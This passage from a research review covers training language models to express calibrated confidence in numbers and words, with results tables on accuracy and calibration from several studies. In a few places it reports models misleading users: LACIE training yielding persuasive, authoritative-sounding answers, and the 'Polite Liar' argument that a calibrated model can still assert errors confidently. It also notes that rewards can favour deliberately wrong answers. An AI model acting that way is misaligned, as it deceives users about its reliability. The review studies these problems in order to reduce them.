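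Most of the improvement came from the reward, not from the written analysis. When the researchers told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09. When they asked the RLVR model to write one, its ECE fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

These runs started from a base model, so they are not post-alignment fine-tuning. Another run started from OLMo 2 7B Instruct, which had already been aligned. RLCR gave it an ECE of 0.09 on HotpotQA, compared with 0.38 for RLVR, at almost the same accuracy (61.3% against 61.7%). But its AUROC was only 0.58, compared with 0.51 for RLVR. This aligned model mostly learned to lower its confidence to a realistic level.

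### Answering at a chosen level of risk

A user may care less about a confidence number than about whether the model answers at all. Kalai and colleagues' proposed grading scheme addresses this by setting a threshold *t* for each question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used this scheme as a reward to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small aligned model, on mathematics problems with random thresholds between 0 and 1. They wanted a single model that would guess freely at *t* = 0 and answer more selectively as *t* rose.

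The model did not learn this. It abstained about as often whatever the threshold in the prompt. Even at *t* = 0, where wrong answers were not penalized, it abstained too often, and its accuracy was often below that of a model trained with ordinary rewards. At *t* = 1, where it should have answered only when certain, it still gave wrong answers.

Wu and colleagues attribute the failure to noise from sampling the thresholds, which kept the model from learning one consistent strategy. Large penalties may also have contributed. A wrong answer loses 99 points at a threshold of 0.99, and the average penalty over all thresholds between 0 and 1 is infinite.

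Their solution removes the threshold from the prompt. The model always answers and states a confidence *q*, and the reward averages what it would have earned at every threshold if it had answered whenever *t* was at most *q* and abstained otherwise. To keep the rewards finite, they rescale them to 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 2*t* − 1 for abstaining, which still makes answering worthwhile exactly when *p* exceeds *t*. With all thresholds equally common, the averages are

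$$\text{right: } \int_0^q 1\,dt + \int_q^1 (2t-1)\,dt = 2q - q^2, \qquad \text{wrong: } \int_0^q (-1)\,dt + \int_q^1 (2t-1)\,dt = -q^2 .$$

These are exactly the RLCR rewards. Training with the squared error therefore prepares a model for users whose risk tolerances are spread evenly across all levels. A developer can later choose whatever threshold suits the task without retraining the model.

Other mixes of users lead to other rewards. If most thresholds are near 0 or 1, the average becomes a logarithmic reward that cuts off very high and very low confidences at a fixed limit. The cut-off keeps the penalty finite, so this version does not reward deliberately wrong answers.

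On BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems, the original model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.715. Ordinary PPO raised it to 0.786, and the squared-error reward raised it to 0.902. A smoothed version of the ECE fell from 0.632 to 0.560 with PPO and to 0.177 with the squared-error reward. The squared-error reward therefore improved both how the model ranked its answers and the level of its confidence, a better result than RLCR achieved with OLMo 2, though 100 problems is a small sample.

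The best-calibrated estimate came from PPO's critic, a second network trained to predict the reward a response will earn, rather than from the model's stated confidence. The critic's prediction at the last token had a smoothed ECE of 0.061 and an AUROC of 0.881. Using it requires running the critic alongside the model, whereas stated confidence requires only the model's output.

Wu and colleagues also had the model rate each step of its solution, although the training data showed only whether the final answer was right. Multiplying the step ratings to get an overall confidence can hide overconfidence. For example, ten steps rated 80% each multiply to 11%, which is sensible for a wrong solution, even though 80% is far too high for the faulty steps. Using the lowest rating instead pushes the model to find the weakest step. With GPT-5 judging which steps were right, the step ratings had an AUROC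 of 0.617 before training, 0.741 after training with multiplication and 0.788 after training with the lowest rating.

### Confidence before and after reasoning

RLCR has the model state its confidence once, after the answer. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) has the model state it both before and after reasoning, because it has different information at each point. Before reasoning, the model can only estimate how often it solves such a problem, while afterwards it can judge the solution it has just written.

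If a model solves a problem in five of eight attempts, the target for its confidence before reasoning is 0.625 in all eight. The target for its confidence after reasoning is 1 in the five successful attempts and 0 in the other three. The total reward combines a squared-error term for each estimate with the usual reward for a right answer and an equal reward for correct formatting.

Using individual results as the target for confidence stated before reasoning would lead to the same best estimate, since they average 0.625, but would make the training signal noisier. Using the shared success rate as the target after reasoning would do more harm, because it would teach the model to state the same confidence for its right and wrong solutions.

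Training on everything at once failed. GRPO adds up the rewards and compares them within a group of attempts at the same problem. The confidence stated before reasoning varied little within a group, so it had little influence on which attempts the training strengthened, and it soon collapsed to a handful of values. Finlay and colleagues therefore trained it alone at first, for 400 of the 500 steps in a 7-billion-parameter model and 100 of the 500 in a 30-billion-parameter model. Their results on new mathematics problems were:

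| Training | 7B ECE | 7B AUROC | 7B accuracy | 30B ECE | 30B AUROC | 30B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR | 0.211 | 0.502 | 78.9% | 0.162 | 0.528 | 83.3% |
| RLCR | 0.092 | 0.753 | 78.6% | 0.029 | 0.807 | 82.6% |
| Confidence before reasoning only | 0.070 | 0.681 | 80.1% | 0.023 | 0.508 | 82.8% |
| CALIBER | 0.028 | 0.806 | 78.0% | 0.022 | 0.797 | 81.7% |
| CALIBER with the targets swapped | 0.024 | 0.790 | 79.3% | 0.087 | 0.739 | 82.3% |

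CALIBER's figures are for the confidence given after reasoning. CALIBER clearly beat RLCR in the smaller model, but the two were nearly equal in the larger one. The larger model that gave its confidence only before reasoning had an excellent ECE but an AUROC close to chance, much like a model that states its overall accuracy every time.

Swapping the targets tests whether each estimate needs its own target. The swap clearly harmed the 30-billion-parameter model but slightly lowered the ECE of the 7-billion-parameter model, so on familiar problems only the larger model's results support using matched targets. All these results are also somewhat optimistic, because Finlay and colleagues used the same test problems to choose which saved version of each model to report.

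### A teacher that has already seen the answer

On-policy distillation can worsen overconfidence. *The Illusion of Certainty* explains why in the common case where the teacher and student are the same model and only the teacher's prompt includes a correct solution.

Suppose the student solves a chemistry problem in 40% of its attempts. The teacher is the same model with the solution in its prompt, and it is right 95% of the time and states a confidence near 1. Distillation trains the student to match the teacher's probabilities at every token, including those of the confidence number, so the student learns to state a confidence near 1 on a problem it usually fails.

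The formal argument compares two probabilities. Let *μ*(*x*) be the student's chance of solving question *x*, and *μ*<sub>T</sub>(*x*, *z*) the teacher's chance when it also sees the information *z*. The student can't see *z*, so its best estimate of the teacher's chance is an average over the possible values of *z*. If *z* were a neutral clue, as likely to lower the estimate as to raise it, this average would equal *μ*(*x*) and do no harm. But developers choose solutions and demonstrations because they help, so on average over the questions

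$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mu_T(x,z)\bigr] > \mathbb{E}\bigl[\mu(x)\bigr] .$$

The overconfidence comes from this selection. The teacher's responses also vary less, because the solution rules out many alternatives. A student trained to match them becomes less varied too, without having the information that justified it. These results describe what the student is trained towards, but measuring how far it moves takes an experiment.

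The proposed repair, calibration-aware on-policy distillation (CaOPD), changes only the confidence number:

1. The student attempts each question several times, usually eight, and an automatic check gives its success rate.
2. The success rate replaces the confidence in one of the student's responses. If three of eight attempts succeed, "1.0" becomes "0.375".
3. The same number replaces the confidence in the solution shown to the teacher.
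4. Distillation then proceeds as usual.

The student still learns its reasoning from the better-informed teacher, but it now learns its confidence from its own success rate on each question. The confidence number comes after the answer, so changing it in the student's response can't affect the tokens before it. Researchers use the same target in supervised fine-tuning, but CaOPD recomputes it as the model improves. Both approaches have the weakness that right and wrong attempts at the same question share a target.

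The experiments cover multiple-choice chemistry questions and tool use, where the model has to choose the right software call for a request. They measure discrimination by strict pairwise ranking (SPR), which is the AUROC without credit for ties, so a model that always states 1.0 scores 0 instead of 0.5. The results for Qwen3-8B were:

| Training | Chemistry accuracy | Chemistry ECE | Chemistry SPR | Tool-use accuracy | Tool-use ECE | Tool-use SPR |
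|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.0% | 0.587 | 0.307 | 64.7% | 0.324 | 0.396 |
| Distillation from demonstrations | 49.1% | 0.486 | 0.387 | 67.6% | 0.321 | 0.085 |
| The same with CaOPD | 50.0% | 0.266 | 0.599 | 70.6% | 0.228 | 0.555 |
| Distillation from successful attempts | 80.6% | 0.157 | 0.571 | 66.2% | 0.298 | 0.504 |
| The same with CaOPD | 80.3% | 0.141 | 0.669 | 70.9% | 0.133 | 0.573 |

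Distillation from demonstrations raised the model's average confidence on tool use to 99.6%, with almost no variation between answers. CaOPD restored that variation and lowered average confidence to 69.9%, close to the model's accuracy of 70.6%. But the expected calibration error (ECE) was still 0.228, because the model was overconfident on some answers and underconfident on others.

CaOPD helped least on chemistry, where distillation from successful attempts had worked best. That distillation had already lowered the ECE to 0.157, mostly because the model's accuracy had caught up with its confidence, and CaOPD lowered it only to 0.141.

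CaOPD can also work without an automatic check, by counting how often the student's attempts match an answer from the teacher. With demonstrations, this gave an ECE of 0.271 on chemistry, almost the same as with the check. The method still requires giving the teacher a good demonstration.

### Does calibration training cost accuracy?

Damani and colleagues report that RLCR keeps the accuracy of ordinary reinforcement learning, while *The Illusion of Certainty* reports a severe loss. Other teams have since run the comparison, usually as a baseline for a method of their own:

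| Study | Model and task | Accuracy, ordinary rewards | Accuracy, RLCR reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, maths | 72.9% | 72.7% |
| Finlay and colleagues | 7B model, maths | 78.9% | 78.6% |
| Finlay and colleagues | 30B model, maths | 83.3% | 82.6% |
| Wu and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Instruct, BeyondAIME | 36.1% | 39.5% |
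| *The Illusion of Certainty* | Qwen3-8B, chemistry | 74.5% | 65.8% |
| *The Illusion of Certainty* | Qwen3-8B, tool use | 65.7% | 61.9% |
| *The Illusion of Certainty* | Olmo 3 7B, chemistry | 59.7% | 53.4% |
| *The Illusion of Certainty* | Olmo 3 7B, tool use | 68.4% | 60.6% |

Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, also tested RLCR independently and found it less accurate than RLVR on average across six mathematics tests. RLCR scored 54.8% against RLVR's 56.9% with Qwen2.5-7B, and 66.0% against 66.6% with Qwen3-8B. The gap was much larger with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, at 52.1% against 59.5%.

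RLCR therefore usually lowers accuracy, by anywhere from almost nothing to nearly nine percentage points. Researchers promoting a competing method reported the large losses, and they have less reason to tune RLCR carefully. That can't be the whole explanation, since Finlay and colleagues were also promoting a competing method and found losses below one point.

The reward itself may also contribute to the loss in accuracy. Under ordinary rewards, a right answer always earns one point more than a wrong one. Under RLCR, the difference at stated confidence *q* is (2*q* − *q*²) − (−*q*²) = 2*q*, or 1.8 points at 90% confidence and only 0.2 at 10%. RLCR therefore rewards improvement less on problems where the model's confidence is low. Lee and Lee's results fit this explanation, as the model with the lowest accuracy before training lost the most. But OLMo 2 started at only 16.4% on HotpotQA and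 finished 0.4 percentage points behind its RLVR version, so low initial accuracy does not always lead to a large loss.

Part of the loss in accuracy seems avoidable. Lee and Lee's method, RL-ARC, has the model state its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer. It penalises any confidence in the reasoning when the answer is wrong, and any gap between the two confidence levels when the answer is right. Its accuracy was 56.5% with Qwen2.5-7B, close to RLVR's, and 56.7% with the Llama model, where it recovered more than half of the loss. It also had a lower ECE than RLCR with both models.

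Another option is to train the answers first and the confidence afterwards. Damani and colleagues took a finished RLVR model and applied the calibration reward only to its analysis and confidence tokens. Its accuracy on HotpotQA was 62.0%, about the same as RLCR's, but its AUROC was 0.53, compared with 0.69 for RLCR. The resulting confidence was reasonable on average but barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

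On chemistry, CaOPD reached 80.3% accuracy and RLCR reached 65.8%, but part of that gap was there before calibration was added. The distillation method underneath CaOPD reached 80.6%, while the ordinary reinforcement learning comparable to RLCR reached 74.5%. Adding calibration therefore lowered accuracy by 0.3 points for CaOPD and 8.7 points for RLCR, and RLCR reduced the ECE only from 0.169 to 0.143.

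These methods have drawbacks besides lower accuracy. Xi and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning requires designing a suitable reward and sampling new responses throughout training, while their supervised method requires neither. CaOPD also needs repeated sampling, although some distillation methods already generate the attempts it uses.

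## Can models be taught graded uncertainty in words as well as numbers?

Most of the methods described so far teach a model to attach a number to its answer. In ordinary conversation a model gives no number, so users judge its confidence from the wording. Researchers have trained models to make that wording reflect their uncertainty, with considerable success on short factual questions. The most direct comparison suggests that this is only slightly harder for models to learn than giving numbers, although wording is much harder to score.

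### Why words are hard to score

"Probably" lacks the fixed meaning of a stated 70%. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) describes hedges such as "I think" and "probably" as highly dependent on context. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) reports that people's perception of hedges varies so much that a distribution of values may represent a phrase better than an average. A trainer who wants to reward a model for using "probably" correctly must first decide whose interpretation to use.

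Models can also convey confidence through cues that a list of hedging phrases would not include. *LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) points to authoritative tone and invented detail, such as a model's claim to remember seeing a film in the cinema.

A long answer can mix correct claims with guesses. A biography, for example, might give the right nationality but a guessed birth year. Readers can't tell which is which from a single confidence level for the whole text, so the model has to hedge each claim separately.

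### Rewarding what a reader can predict

Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, measure the forecasts readers make from a model's text, which avoids having to give each phrase a numerical value. They call a model linguistically calibrated if people who read its text can then make calibrated forecasts about related questions. Suppose a doctor reads a model's clinical notes and then puts a probability on each possible diagnosis. If the diagnoses the doctor rates at 60% turn out right 60% of the time, the notes are calibrated for that doctor, whatever words they contain.

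Training has two steps. First, the base version of Llama 2 7B writes several paragraphs on a topic, and a stronger model summarises them, with confidence statements that reflect how often each claim appeared. Llama learns by SFT to write such summaries directly. Reinforcement learning then rewards each text *z* by

$$R = \log f(x,z)_y ,$$

where *f*(*x*, *z*)<sub>*y*</sub> is the probability that a reader of the text gives to *y*, the right answer to question *x*. If condition A has a 60% chance and B has 40%, a note that conveys exactly this earns 0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4 = −0.67 on average. A note that makes the doctor 99% sure of A earns −1.85.

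This reward depends on the probability of the right answer. A deliberately wrong text leaves that probability close to zero, so the reward does not encourage deliberately wrong answers, although a logarithmic penalty on a model's stated confidence can do so. Human readers would have been too expensive during training, so the training used a small model instead.

Human readers made the forecasts in the final trivia test and were told to ignore what they already knew. Their forecasts had an ECE of 0.116, compared with 0.404 when they read text from a version of Llama trained only for factual accuracy. Both versions led readers to the right answer about 60% of the time. After the SFT step alone, the ECE was 0.163.

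Band and colleagues also had the model write biographies, a task it had not been trained on, and checked each claim. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.266, compared with 0.601 for the version trained for accuracy. More of its claims were also correct (46.8% against 39.9%), though Band and colleagues attribute at least some of this kind of gain to vaguer claims. In a biography of a racing-car designer, for example, the only claim marked as certain was that he had a profound impact on Formula 1.

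This work started from a base model, so it isn't fine-tuning after alignment. Many of the confidence statements were also numbers inside sentences, such as "I estimate with 75% confidence". The results show that a model can express graded confidence throughout its prose, but not that it would do as well using phrases alone.

### Training against a listener

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues' method, LACIE, trains a model on whether a listener would believe its answers. A speaker model answers each of 10,000 trivia questions ten times. Software removes the answer itself from each response, and a listener model then rates how likely it is to accept the response based on the phrasing that remains. Accepting a right answer and rejecting a wrong one rank equally as the best outcomes, followed by rejecting a right answer and, last, accepting a wrong one. DPO then trains the speaker to prefer responses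 with better outcomes.

On new trivia questions, the AUROC of the listener's ratings rose from 0.63 to 0.79 for the chat version of Mistral-7B, from 0.59 to 0.72 for Llama 3 8B and from 0.61 to 0.70 for Llama 3 70B. But Llama 3 8B's AUROC also reached 0.71 when the team trained it only to prefer right answers to wrong ones, so the listener was not always responsible for the gain.

Five people then judged answers to about 80 questions that they could not answer themselves. They accepted 32 wrong answers from the original Mistral base model and 17 from the trained one. They also accepted 31 right answers from the original model and 30 from the trained one. The test was small and did not include a chat model.

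LACIE rewards persuasion as well as candour, because a correct answer earns a higher reward when the listener accepts it. The trained model hedged and abstained more, but it also gave more detail and sounded more authoritative. It gave the month of the attack on Pearl Harbor with 100% confidence and the comment "Duh". A mistake delivered in the same tone would be harder to spot.

### Matching the words to the model's own answers

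Both of these methods need an answer key, but *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that needs only the model's own answers. It aims to make the model's wording faithful, meaning that the confidence it expresses matches how consistently it answers when asked the same question repeatedly.

They use a measure from *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024). For each assertion *a* in a response, *C*(*a*) is the share of the model's other answers that do not contradict it, and *D*(*a*) is how certain the assertion sounds, both between 0 and 1. The faithfulness of a response with *n* assertions is

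$$F = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{a} |D(a) - C(a)| .$$

If a model names a film's director without hedging but only 40% of its answers agree, the gap between its expressed certainty and its consistency is 0.6, so its faithfulness is 0.4. A model's overall score is the average faithfulness within each of ten consistency bands, averaged across the bands. A model that always sounds certain scores about 0.5, because the average consistency across the bands is about 0.5.

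To build the training data, Eikema and colleagues drew ten answers to each of 5,654 questions from PopQA, a difficult factual test. They gave each answer one of nine phrases according to its consistency, from "impossible" (up to 10%) through "possible" (40 to 55%) to "certain" (above 90%). The scale comes from research on how people interpret such phrases. Another model wove the phrase into the answer, or a template added it at the end. They then fine-tuned instruction-tuned models on the results. OLMo 2 13B had these faithfulness scores:

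| Version of OLMo 2 13B | PopQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Original, asked to express uncertainty | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Trained, hedge added at the end | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Trained, hedge woven in | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Trained to predict a number | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.78 |

The original model sounded almost equally certain however consistent its answers were, and asking it to hedge helped only a little. Training helped far more and lowered accuracy by at most 3.6 percentage points. The hedges woven into its answers scored only 0.01 to 0.03 below the numbers. Even that gap may exaggerate how hard it is to express uncertainty in words, because GPT-5 had to judge how certain each sentence sounded, which adds errors that numbers avoid. The numbers came from a separate output layer, so this was not quite a test of a model writing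 "70%". A different set of phrases worked equally well, with a score of 0.80 on PopQA.

High scores did not guarantee sensible answers. About a third of the trained model's PopQA answers used the word "impossible". When asked who directed one film, the model said that a particular person was unlikely to be the director, but suggested no one else. A reader would take this as evidence against that person, when the model had only failed to settle on an answer.

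### Faithful wording and accurate wording

A model's wording can be faithful to how consistently it gives an answer without matching how likely that answer is to be right. In an example from Steyvers and colleagues, a model gives an answer eight times out of ten, but the answer has only a 35% chance of being right. On the scale above, the faithful phrase is "quite likely" and the accurate one is "somewhat doubtful". Conversely, if a model is right half the time and calls every answer "possible", its wording matches its accuracy on average, but is unfaithful if it repeats some answers every time and others hardly ever.

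Eikema and colleagues defend faithfulness as a goal separate from accuracy. They argue that earlier training should make the model's answers correct, and fine-tuning should only reveal how uncertain the model is about them. Training for accuracy requires information about which answers are right, and may replace the model's own uncertainty with new knowledge about the task. They acknowledge that a faithful model can still be confidently wrong. Someone deciding whether to act on an answer therefore needs accuracy, while faithfulness is better evidence that the wording depends on the model's own uncertainty.

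### Adding the words afterwards

Some researchers calibrate a number first and convert it to words later. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) use reinforcement learning to teach a model to give a numerical confidence for each sentence. They mainly reward confidence that matches the consistency of the model's answers, and add rewards for correctness and for calibration against accuracy. Another model then replaces the numbers with hedges. This lets developers change the style without repeating the training, and avoids the tendency of reinforcement learning to settle on a few repeated phrases.

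The method also asks the model to predict how faithful its confidences are. If *F* is the share of sentences whose confidence is close enough to the measured consistency, and *F̂* is the model's prediction of that share, then

$$Z = 1 - (\hat F - F)^2 .$$

When a response is more faithful than the average of its group, training multiplies the faithfulness part of its advantage by 1 + *Z*. This multiplier is larger when the model's prediction is closer to *F*, the share of sentences that are close enough. If four of five sentences are close enough, *F* is 0.8, and a prediction of 0.9 gives a multiplier of 1.99, while a prediction of 0.3 gives 1.75. This feedback improved results by up to 63% over ordinary reinforcement learning. Human judges preferred the resulting hedges to those of the strongest competing method in 96% of comparisons on average, for qualities such as naturalness and helpfulness.

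Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, leave the answering model's weights alone and rewrite its responses:

1. They estimate a distribution of confidence for the response, from its wording, its token probabilities or the agreement among 20 answers.
2. They correct the distribution's mean *μ* using *μ*′ = σ(*w* logit(*μ*) + *b*), where σ is the logistic function, logit is its inverse, and *w* and *b* come from answers already marked right or wrong. They leave its concentration, which reflects how far readers agree, unchanged.
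3. They search a collection of hedges for the five whose distributions are closest to the corrected one.
4. A language model rewrites the response with the help of those hedges.

When agreement among answers was the signal, this method cut a version of the ECE by 50% on MMLU, 59% on the reading test SQuAD 2.0 and 45% on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. It worked less well when the rewriting model was given the corrected distribution without suggested hedges. Yeh and colleagues also report better "faithfulness", by which they mean how little the truth would surprise a reader. This concerns accuracy rather than the model's own consistency.

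The main weakness is that the readers were three small language models, which both assigned values to the hedges and judged the rewritten answers. Yeh and colleagues checked these models against human ratings, but people might still read the answers differently. The method also shows that a system can produce calibrated wording even when the model that answers the questions has learned nothing.

### A separate direction for expressed doubt

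Activations show why a model's wording may not match its uncertainty. In *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) averaged a model's activations on questions it answered with strong hedging and subtracted the average for questions it answered firmly. Adding the resulting direction to the activations made answers more hesitant, and subtracting it made them firmer. A direction found on one set of questions also worked on two others.

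They then compared the uncertainty expressed in each model's answers with its semantic uncertainty, a measure of how much the meaning varies between repeated answers. The correlations, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship, were:

| Model | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
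| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.59 |

The lowest figures exaggerate the mismatch. A model that says "I don't know" every time expresses great uncertainty, but its semantic uncertainty is low because its answers all mean the same thing. Llama 3.1 8B declined 43% of the PopQA questions. But refusals can't explain all of the mismatch, because the correlations for the three smaller models were also weak on Natural Questions, where they declined fewer than 10% of the questions.

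Ji and colleagues used the direction to add doubt when semantic uncertainty exceeded expressed uncertainty. Averaged over the three tests, confident false answers from Llama 3.1 8B fell from 32% to 22%, while refusals rose from 19% to 28%. On Natural Questions, the real direction reduced confident false answers from 40% to 26%, while a random direction reduced them to 35%. On TriviaQA, a random direction achieved most of the reduction, so the evidence for this particular direction is weaker there.

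### Can good calibration hide misleading language?

DeVilling (2025) argues in *The Polite Liar* that a model can be perfectly calibrated and still mislead its users. Suppose it has 70% confidence in each of 50 trivia answers and gets 35 right, so its calibration error on those answers is zero. If every response reads "The answer is X", users get no warning about the 15 mistakes. DeVilling concludes that calibration measures a model's probabilities rather than its assertions, and blames RLHF for rewarding fluent, confident language over honest doubt.

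The example depends on the user never seeing the 70%, so it is a stronger objection to relying on token probabilities or probes than to having the model state its confidence. But even a stated number can conflict with the surrounding prose, as in the contradictory responses that Xi and colleagues filtered out of Probe-SD's training data.

DeVilling offers no new data, but other experiments support the claim that a model's numerical confidence and its wording can differ. Kumaran could calibrate the token probabilities of aligned models well by rescaling them, which doesn't change the text that users read. The original OLMo 2 had a faithfulness score of 0.52, which means its ordinary wording revealed little about how consistent its answers were.

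The evidence for blaming RLHF is weaker. Leng and colleagues found that reward models gave higher scores to answers with high confidence ratings, which could make the problem worse. But models without RLHF also hedge badly. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) found that GPT-2 Medium expressed uncertainty in 4.0% of its answers to familiar questions and 3.7% of its answers to unfamiliar ones. GPT-2 is small and old, and the test had only 30 questions, but the Mistral base model in the LACIE experiments also sounded about equally confident whether it was right or wrong. Pretraining alone apparently doesn't teach models to hedge when they are unsure.

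DeVilling also argues that the remedy is training in "communicative humility" rather than better calibration metrics. The two are compatible, because a metric can assess the wording of a model's answers. Band and colleagues score the forecasts people make after reading a text, so a model that wrote "The answer is X" every time and was right 70% of the time would score badly if its readers believed it.

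## Does trained confidence carry over to new domains and new ways of asking?

Calibration training covers a limited set of subjects and question formats, and its benefits carry over only partly to new subjects. Overconfidence usually falls, but the remaining calibration error is often several times larger than on familiar questions. Changing the form of the question can reduce the benefits more than changing the subject. For example, models trained to rate their confidence in single answers got no better at judging which of two questions they were more likely to answer correctly.

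### Three familiar subjects and three new ones

Steyvers and colleagues ran the most systematic test, on two aligned models, GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. They set the target confidence to the accuracy they had observed at each level of agreement among ten answers, plus or minus a random amount of up to five percentage points. This noise did not measurably change calibration or discrimination, but it kept the model from repeating a few fixed numbers. On trivia, GPT-4.1-mini stated 81 different confidence values after training with the noise and 12 after training without it.

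The training questions were 2,000 academic questions from MMLU-Pro, 2,000 school mathematics problems from GSM8K and 800 trivia questions from TriviaQA. After training on one of these sources, GPT-4.1-mini was tested on new questions from the same source. Its ECE fell by 0.57 on average and its AUROC rose by 0.17. Accuracy hardly changed, so better answers can't explain the gain in AUROC.

An ordinary user would notice a smaller improvement than the fall of 0.57 suggests. Steyvers and colleagues left out many questions on which all ten of the model's answers agreed, which made the remaining set harder. The model's most common answer was right on 46% of all GSM8K questions but on only 23% of those in the test. An overconfident model is worse calibrated on harder questions, so training has more error to remove.

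The new subjects were medicine (1,373 clinical questions from MetaMedQA), law (649 questions from LegalBench) and common misconceptions (790 questions from TruthfulQA, each offering the right answer and a popular false belief). The models in this table trained on all three familiar sources, either to rate single answers or both to rate answers and to compare questions:

| Model and test | ECE, untrained | ECE, ratings only | ECE, both tasks | AUROC, untrained | AUROC, ratings only | AUROC, both tasks |
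|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, medicine | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, law | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, misconceptions | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, medicine | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, law | 0.34 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, misconceptions | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.63 |

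Across the three new tests, training on ratings alone lowered GPT-4.1-mini's ECE by only 0.03 on average and raised its AUROC by 0.05. The model was less overconfident on the new tests before training, so its ECE after training is a fairer comparison than the size of the drop. That ECE was 0.18 to 0.20 on the new tests and 0.04 to 0.08 on familiar ones. In medicine and law, Llama's ECE after training was much closer to its level on familiar tests.

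Calibration on misconceptions got worse in both models. Both were right about 80% of the time before training, so their usual high confidence happened to roughly match their accuracy. Training on hard questions probably taught them to state lower confidence, even on this test, where they were usually right.

Variety in the training data helped. GPT-4.1-mini's ECE on GSM8K fell from 0.75 to 0.38 after training on trivia alone, and to 0.06 after training on all three sources. Training on trivia alone also lowered its accuracy on GSM8K from 21% to 6%, perhaps because it learned to answer in the style of trivia. Training on GSM8K alone lowered its ECE on trivia from 0.41 to 0.10, but also lowered its AUROC there from 0.75 to 0.71.

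### Rating one answer and comparing two questions

Steyvers and colleagues also trained models to choose, before answering two questions, which one they were more likely to answer correctly. The right choice in training was the question with the more consistent answers. If a model used the same internal estimate for confidence ratings and comparisons, training on either task should improve the other.

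Training on one task did not reliably improve the other. After training only on comparisons, GPT-4.1-mini had the same average ECE as before when rating single answers in the three new subjects, and its AUROC was 0.02 lower. The unchanged ECE is unsurprising because the comparison examples contained no confidence numbers, but the training could have raised AUROC by improving how the model ranked its answers. After training only on ratings, the model chose the question with the more consistent answers about two percentage points less often than before.

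Comparison training raised the share of choices that favoured the more consistent question by 12 percentage points on familiar sources and by 7 on new ones. Each skill therefore carried over to new subjects better than to the other task.

The untrained model's results also depended on the form of the question. On GSM8K, its ratings had an AUROC of 0.53, barely better than chance. Yet when it answered only one question of a pair correctly, it had chosen that question 75% of the time. These pairs were easier to rank than random ones because the two questions always differed in consistency. But the MMLU-Pro pairs also differed in this way, and the model chose correctly only 55% of the time on those.

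Training on both tasks together improved the ratings further. Compared with training on ratings alone, it lowered average ECE on the new tests by 0.04 for GPT-4.1-mini and 0.03 for Llama, and raised AUROC by 0.03 for both. On comparisons, GPT-4.1-mini chose the more consistent question in 73% of pairs, up from 67% after training on comparisons alone, while Llama fell from 69% to 66%. Joint training apparently also used more examples, which may account for some of the gain. Because it covered both formats, the results can't show whether the models would perform well in a third.

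Smaller changes in the request can also affect accuracy and calibration. When Damani and colleagues told a model trained with RLCR to skip its written analysis of what could be wrong, its average ECE on unfamiliar tests rose from 0.21 to 0.26. A version trained on mathematics after a short round of SFT often worked out the right answer to a non-mathematical question but then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a line to the prompt to warn against this raised its accuracy on unfamiliar tests from 43.8% to 49.8%, but its ECE rose from 0.18 to 0.21 and its AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.62.

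Xi and colleagues found that the order of the options in a multiple-choice question affected models' confidence, though it should not. After Probe-SD, which teaches a model to state a probe's estimate, the effect was about half as large as after training on accuracy over repeated answers.

### How the other training methods carry over

Other methods also improve calibration on tests outside their training data. In the table below, "before" refers to the model without calibration training:

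| Method and model | Trained on | Tested on | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR, Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA | Six other tests | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| RLCR, OLMo 2 7B | HotpotQA | The same six | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| RLCR, Qwen2.5-7B | Maths | Five non-maths tests | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| CALIBER, 7B | Maths | GPQA | 0.419 | 0.093 | 0.584 | 0.585 |
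| CALIBER, 7B | Maths | TriviaQA | 0.276 | 0.082 | 0.763 | 0.809 |
| CALIBER, 7B | Maths | SimpleQA | 0.720 | 0.296 | 0.592 | 0.669 |
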